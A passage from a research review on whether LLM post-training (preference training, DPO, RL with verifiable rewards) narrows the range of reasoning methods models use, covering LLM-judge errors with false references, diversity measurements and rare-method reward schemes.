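All of these methods assume that the reference is correct. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested what happens when it isn't. Five models marked 1,151 answers to school and university physics questions, which GPT-3.5 had written and three people had already marked. The models marked every answer without a solution, with the correct solution and with a false one. To make the false solutions, the researchers had a model change the correct answer in a simple way, such as reversing its sign or multiplying it by ten. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the marks available:

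| Judge | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1% | 8.3% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2% | 7.0% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5% | 11.2% | 36.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2% | 10.1% | 38.4% |
| Average of the five marks | 12.7% | 8.3% | 31.6% |

Every judge was much less accurate when given a false solution than when given none. Often a judge gave almost no marks to a correct answer because it did not match the false solution. For five questions worth several marks, all five judges gave zero to an answer that people had given full marks. The instructions may have encouraged this by telling the judges to compare each answer with the solution and be strict, although they also allowed credit for a clearly correct alternative method.

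Even a correct solution mainly helped the judges grade wrong answers. Among the 652 answers that people had given full marks, the error of the judges' average mark was 7.9% without a solution and 8.4% with the correct one. Yeadon and colleagues also counted the answers on which all five judges completely disagreed with people. With the correct solution, the number that people gave zero and the judges gave full marks fell from 13 to 2, but the number that people gave full marks and the judges gave zero rose from 9 to 12. That increase is too small to prove much. The judges were already rigid without a solution, rejecting 9.361 yards where the textbook's answer was 9.4, and a reasonable estimate of how many books fit in a library. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that a solution may add to such rejections by giving the judges a stricter template.

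These are differences in rounding, estimation and phrasing, and most of the questions were worth only one or two marks. The experiment shows that judges rely heavily on a reference, but it doesn't show how they treat a long, valid argument that uses another method.

False references also occur without anybody planting them. The problem that Zheng and colleagues print to illustrate their step lists has a wrong reference answer. The task is to combine 78, 2, 13, 91, 1 and 30 to make 6. Each addition or subtraction earns 1 point, each multiplication or division earns 2, and reaching 6 earns another 6. The aim is to score as many points as possible. The reference answer is

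$$(78 \div 2 \div 13) + (91 - 1) \div 30 = 6,$$

which earns 14 points and is supposedly the best possible. But

$$30 \div \big((78 \times 2 - 91) \div 13\big) \times 1 = 6$$

uses four multiplications or divisions and only one subtraction, so it earns 15. A grader who trusted the reference would mark this better solution wrong. Adding more references would not help unless one of them contained the better answer. The grader would have to check the arithmetic and count the points itself, which takes only a few seconds here but could take days for a research calculation.

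### Graders whose marks train a model

A grader can teach a model to avoid a method only if its marks affect the model's training. The physics judges and the STEPSTEM scores only measured finished work. Ma and colleagues used their grader to pick the best of 16 proofs that o3 had written for each of 29 problems. The chosen proofs averaged 4.14 points out of 7, compared with 4.62 for the proofs that human experts had scored highest. The grader might have passed over proofs that used a method it undervalued, but the selection did not train o3. Ma's team and Mahdavi's team both suggest using their graders as rewards in training, though neither did so.

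Zheng and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro judge the steps of about 33,000 solutions, then trained a smaller model to predict its verdicts. They gave Gemini the final answer but no reference steps, much as OpenAI did with its PRM800K labellers.

The procedure could still penalise unusual methods. The judge had to decide whether each step was necessary as well as correct, and might consider an unusual opening unnecessary. If the solution's answer differed from the reference answer, the judge had to look for errors again without solving the problem. Given how much the physics judges relied on false solutions, a wrong reference answer could lead a judge to reject valid steps, and the smaller model would then learn from those labels. Zheng and colleagues used the smaller model only to score solutions, so they did not test whether training a language model on those scores would change the methods it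 uses.

If a developer trained a language model on marks from a reference-based grader, the effect would depend on how the references were chosen. The language model would receive only its marks, not the references. If most references used the standard method, answers using that method would get higher marks, and the model could learn to use it more often, even on new problems. If the references used a wide variety of methods, the penalties would fall on different methods for different problems and would partly cancel out. Scoring each answer against the closest of several references would reduce the penalties. A developer can also reward alternatives explicitly, as Xie and colleagues did by including alternative solution paths among the criteria for extra credit.

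## Whether training narrows the range of reasoning, and what causes it

If preference training penalises unconventional reasoning, models should solve problems in fewer ways after training. Researchers have often found this narrowing, but they have also found it in models trained only on automatic checks of their answers, so narrowing alone does not show that annotators' preferences caused it.

### Counting solved problems and counting methods

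Researchers often measure a model's range with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves each of them in 5% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@100 is over 99%. After training, it solves one problem 90% of the time and the other never. Its pass@1 has risen to 45% and its pass@100 has fallen to 50%. A drop in pass@k at large *k* therefore means that the model can no longer solve some problems it could solve before, even with many attempts.

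However, pass@k doesn't measure how many methods a model uses. A model that always adds up the rounds of the tournament gets full marks on that problem at every *k*, even if it has stopped counting losers. To measure strategy diversity, researchers sample many solutions, keep the correct ones and group them by method. They can count the groups or calculate an effective number of methods, which also reflects how evenly the model uses them. On one common scale, 16 solutions split equally between two methods score 2, while a split of 15 to 1 scores about 1.3.

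Comparing the solutions' texts takes less work, but it can mislead. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of solving *x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0. Two solutions that use the quadratic formula can look different because one shows more intermediate steps, whereas factoring is a different method. A measure based on wording could count the extra steps as diversity.

### Early evidence on preference training

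Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, first on example summaries and then by RLHF, with a reward model built from about 64,000 human comparisons. Both before and after RLHF, the model wrote 16 summaries of each post. The summaries of a post were much more alike in wording and meaning after RLHF, but a third measure, based on how often they contradicted or implied each other, showed no meaningful difference. Initial tests on general instructions also showed no meaningful difference, although the researchers suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers.

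Two of their results suggest that the raters' preferences were not the whole cause. When they used the same reward model only to pick the best of 16 summaries, without further training, summaries of different posts stayed about as varied as before. RLHF made them somewhat more alike, so the training itself must have contributed. Strengthening the drift penalty, which holds the model closer to its starting point, reduced diversity further, although it might have been expected to preserve more of the original variety.

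*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) compared five pairs of models, one in each pair with preference training and one without. The models simulated groups of people and answered questions such as which colour each person associated with a word. The preference-trained models generally produced less varied groups. However, only one of them had learned from human feedback, while the other four had learned from AI feedback. That one was compared with a base model, so the comparison also includes the effect of training on example answers. Associating words with colours is also very different from solving problems.

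### Losses before any preference data

Later work measured diversity after every stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The Think and Instruct versions went through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, and the researchers measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity:

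| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its diversity before it saw any preference data. Its 2.3 million example answers came from only two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues think this is why the loss was so large. The Instruct version started from the Think version's fine-tuned model and regained some diversity by training on examples from more sources. It then lost 23 points during DPO, which fits the idea that training on preferences narrows a model's range. But some of those preferences came from a GPT model, so the loss doesn't measure the effect of human raters alone.

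The results for mathematics fit the claim less well. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, DPO slightly increased the Instruct version's diversity. The reinforcement learning that followed, which rewarded correct answers, removed 37% of the base model's diversity, the largest loss in any stage other than supervised fine-tuning.

Some of the diversity is lost because training removes mistakes, and there are many ways to be wrong. Karouzos and colleagues separated this loss from narrowing among correct answers, which accounted for 57% to 64% of the loss on mathematics and less than 10% on one programming test. The base model's correct answers had little variety to lose. They amounted to about 1.7 effectively different answers, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the trained models on most of the tasks with checkable answers. RL-Zero's high diversity came with low accuracy. Its versions solved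 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for the Think version.

The researchers removed the models' private reasoning before measuring anything, so a model could have used several methods privately but displayed similar solutions, or used similar methods privately but displayed different solutions.

Training on examples doesn't have to reduce diversity. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained four models on programs that many different people had written to solve the same coding problems. They compared the similarity between two of a model's programs with the similarity between two people's programs. Before training, the ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 across the models, where 1 means the model's programs vary as much as people's. With more examples, the ratio moved towards 1, whether it had started above or below.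 Supervised fine-tuning seems to teach a model roughly the variety in its examples, which may be small if the examples come from two models.

### Narrowing without raters

Raters have no direct influence on reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained this way with the base models they came from. The trained models did better when allowed one attempt or a few, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

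A base model could gain this advantage by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so guessing explains little of the base model's success on those problems.

These results concern which problems a model can solve. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured the range of solutions directly, using a number puzzle for which a program can list every valid solution. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, one can write 4 × 7 − 9 + 5, or 4 × 9 − 7 − 5, or (9 − 5) × 7 − 4. They gave each model 320 attempts at every puzzle and calculated the share of the valid solutions that it found. PPO and GRPO are two reinforcement learning algorithms, and GRPO is the one DeepSeek used to train R1:

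| Stage of training | Attempts that succeeded | Valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 26.8% |

In both runs, the model succeeded more often but found fewer of the solutions. The base model found few solutions mainly because it rarely wrote an answer in a usable format, so Zhou and Li measure the decline from step 50. The share of solutions found also halved on puzzles that the model could solve throughout training, so harder puzzles do not explain the decline.

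After PPO training, the model produced certain solutions less often mostly because it seldom started them, even though it had become better at completing them. Zhou and Li supplied only the first number and operation, such as "4 ×", and let the model continue. For openings that the PPO-trained model seldom used, this raised the rate of valid solutions with that opening from 1.8% to 21.2%. With the same help, the model from step 50 reached only 11.3%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly finds that this kind of training changes a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

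These solutions were all equally conventional and earned the same reward, but the model still came to use fewer of them. Zhou and Li also found that reinforcement learning made a model's first calculation less varied on ordinary mathematics tests. However, an Olmo 3 model trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then answer-based training became more accurate without its first calculations becoming less varied. The order of the stages or the data used in them may therefore matter as much as the reward.

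### How common methods crowd out rare ones

Reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model writes. Suppose a model solves a problem by a familiar method in 45% of attempts and by an unusual one in 5%, and fails in the rest. In 100 attempts, the familiar method receives 45 rewards and the unusual one receives 5. If each reward multiplies a method's relative weight by 1.01, the ratio of familiar to unusual solutions grows from 9 to 1 to about 13 to 1. The familiar method then receives a larger share of the rewards in the next round.

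The unusual method may also receive no reward because the model doesn't use it in any of the sampled attempts. Developers often sample only eight attempts per problem, and a method used 5% of the time is missing from 66% of such groups.

This is consistent with the earlier result that, under a drift penalty, two equally rewarded answers keep the ratio they had in the base model, because that result describes the best possible model, not how the model changes during training. Many developers also set the drift penalty to zero for this kind of training. Any mixture of correct methods then earns the maximum reward, so once the model has shifted towards one method, through chance or frequent sampling, nothing restores the original ratio.

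*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) reports the bias in a model that writes proofs for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Lean accepts any valid proof, however strange, so the reward did not favour familiar arguments. The researchers ranked each theorem's correct proofs by how likely the original model was to write them. Training with GRPO often made the most likely proofs even more likely, but almost never raised the probability of the least likely ones. GRPO's objective does not favour common proofs, so He and colleagues attribute the bias to the way the optimiser updates the model.

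They tried to correct it by reducing the reward for proofs that the model already found likely. In a group of 32 attempts, a correct proof earned 0.75 if it was the most likely and about 0.99 if it was the least likely, while a wrong proof still earned 0. They also updated the model twice on each batch instead of once. Once the likely proofs reach the limit on how far an update can raise their probability, the second update mainly affects the others. During training, the original model would have solved 7,707 of the 9,600 theorems. Standard GRPO solved 7,860, and GRPO with both changes solved 8,065. With the second update but no lower reward for likely proofs, it solved 8,008, so the reward change accounts for only part of the gain. The reward change also slightly reduced success on the first one or two attempts. As with typicality bias, "unlikely" here describes a proof's exact text, so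 an unlikely proof need not use an unusual method.

Longer training makes the narrowing worse. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the same problems for 20 rounds. Between rounds 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, most of the training weight went to problems the model already solved in at least seven of eight attempts. Further training on these problems could hardly increase the number it solved, but it could still concentrate the model on the solutions it already produced most often.

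If rewarding common successes causes the narrowing, penalising failures should cause less of it. *CoRPO* (2025) describes earlier experiments that fit this prediction. Training only on penalties for wrong attempts improved pass@k at both small and large *k*, while training only on rewards for correct attempts reduced diversity.

### Evidence that training also adds solutions

Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. Chen and colleagues reply that a fall in pass@k can hide gains. In their study, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, although the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This rise is stronger evidence against Yue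 and colleagues' conclusion than the newly solved problems are, because the base model might have solved those with more attempts.

Training could also make long, unusual arguments practical by making each step more reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that errors compound over a chain of reasoning. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 20-step argument in about 1% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in 36%. A model could therefore learn reliable steps from ordinary problems and use them in an argument it could almost never finish before. Zhou and Li's model improved in this way at completing solutions that it no longer began on its own.

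Other researchers have reported that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded what models could solve, according to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes the current consensus as a compromise view that training mostly improves a model's choices on problems it can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability.

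### Paying more for rare methods

Hu and colleagues tried to prevent the narrowing by rewarding rare methods directly. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem, and a checker scores them.
2. GRPO scores each solution relative to the group, as in R1's training. The result, *z*, is positive for correct solutions and negative for wrong ones.
3. A larger model reads all eight solutions and groups them by their overall method. Its instructions are to ignore differences in smaller steps.
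4. The training algorithm divides each solution's *z* by a power of the number of solutions in its group:

$$\text{weight in training} = \frac{z}{f^{\alpha}}$$

Here *f* is the size of the group and α sets the strength of the adjustment. This α is unrelated to the one for typicality bias. At α = 0 the method is ordinary GRPO.

Suppose five of the eight solutions to the tournament problem correctly add up the rounds, one counts losers and two are wrong. Each correct solution has a *z* of about 0.58. Under ordinary GRPO, adding up the rounds receives five times as much total reinforcement as counting losers. At α = 1, each of the five solutions gets a fifth of 0.58 while the one that counts losers keeps the full 0.58, so the two methods receive equal totals. The adjustment cancels the advantage a method gets from appearing more often, but it cannot reinforce a method that never appears.

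It can also help the wrong solutions. If one of the eight solutions used the lucky argument, it would pass an answer check and get full weight because it was rare. The formula also reduces the penalty for failed attempts at common methods but not at rare ones, so a model still learning an unusual method would receive the full penalty for its early mistakes.

Hu and colleagues tested the procedure in mathematics, physics and medicine. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B as pass@k averaged over every *k* from 1 to 256. The second row uses only the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam:

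| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary GRPO | Extra weight for rare methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30.2% | 27.3% | 33.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.1% | 27.3% | 29.1% |
| Olympiad physics | 32.2% | 30.4% | 34.7% |
| Medical diagnosis | 68.2% | 68.6% | 69.0% |

Ordinary GRPO lowered the average on three of the four tests. Giving rare methods more weight raised it above its original level on two of those three, but only restored it on the third, Humanity's Last Exam. The gain in medicine was small, perhaps because all the models soon approached the same ceiling when given more attempts.

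Hu and colleagues also counted the methods each model used, because better pass@k does not prove that a model uses more of them. For 20 difficult AIME problems, they collected human solutions, grouped them by main idea and checked which ideas appeared among each model's correct solutions in 32 attempts. Their trained model covered more of the human ideas than the original on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, coverage rose from two of the five ideas to all five.

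This is some of the most direct evidence that a reward can widen a model's range of valid methods. But the count compared the new model with the original, not with one trained by ordinary GRPO, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the extra weight. It also left out valid methods that none of the human solutions used.

The grouping matters because it rewards differences in method rather than wording. In *DRA-GRPO*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had earlier reduced the reward for solutions whose text resembled the others. They pointed out that ordinary answer checking gives every correct solution full marks, regardless of method. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 54.8% to 56.7%, but a reworded standard solution could also earn the higher reward.

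### New constructions in mathematics

Leading models produced unconventional mathematics in 2026 despite all these pressures. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. The proof also has a formal version for the Lean proof assistant.

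By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. A reader can check such an example by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output.

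These results rule out the possibility that current training eliminates unconventional reasoning, but they are weaker evidence about how often models use it. A method that almost never appears in everyday answers can still produce a famous proof if a model makes enough attempts. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a construction on each attempt, a million independent attempts will find it at least once 63% of the time, and a reliable checker can then identify it.

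Both results also come from mathematics, where an argument can be checked even if it looks strange. Lean can check a step whether or not it seems natural to a reader, and a mathematician can accept the counterexample without knowing how anyone thought of it. A rater comparing two legal arguments or two informal explanations has no such check, and might still prefer the familiar one. Success in mathematics therefore doesn't show that raters avoid penalising unconventional reasoning in those cases.

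### Isolating the raters' share

To measure how much raters contribute to any narrowing, researchers would have to change the raters' choices and keep everything else the same. The two-copy experiment suggested earlier for judges would also work for models that write solutions. One copy would learn from the raters' actual choices, and the other from the same choices with a coin toss replacing them whenever both solutions were valid.

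Each copy would then write several hundred solutions to new problems, and mathematicians would discard the invalid ones and group the rest by method. If the copy trained on real choices used unusual methods less often than the other copy, the raters' choices would have caused the difference. If the range of methods narrowed equally in both copies, the cause would be something else, such as the algorithm or the mix of solutions in the training pairs. A third copy, trained only on answer checks, would show how large the raters' effect is compared with the narrowing that happens without them.

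The training data would need to include many pairs in which both solutions are valid but use different methods, because the coin toss affects only those pairs. Researchers could find them with a grouping procedure like that of Hu and colleagues. They could also use Zhou and Li's test, giving each copy the opening step of an unusual method. If the copy trained on real choices could still finish the solution, the raters' choices would have trained it to avoid the method without removing its ability to use it.
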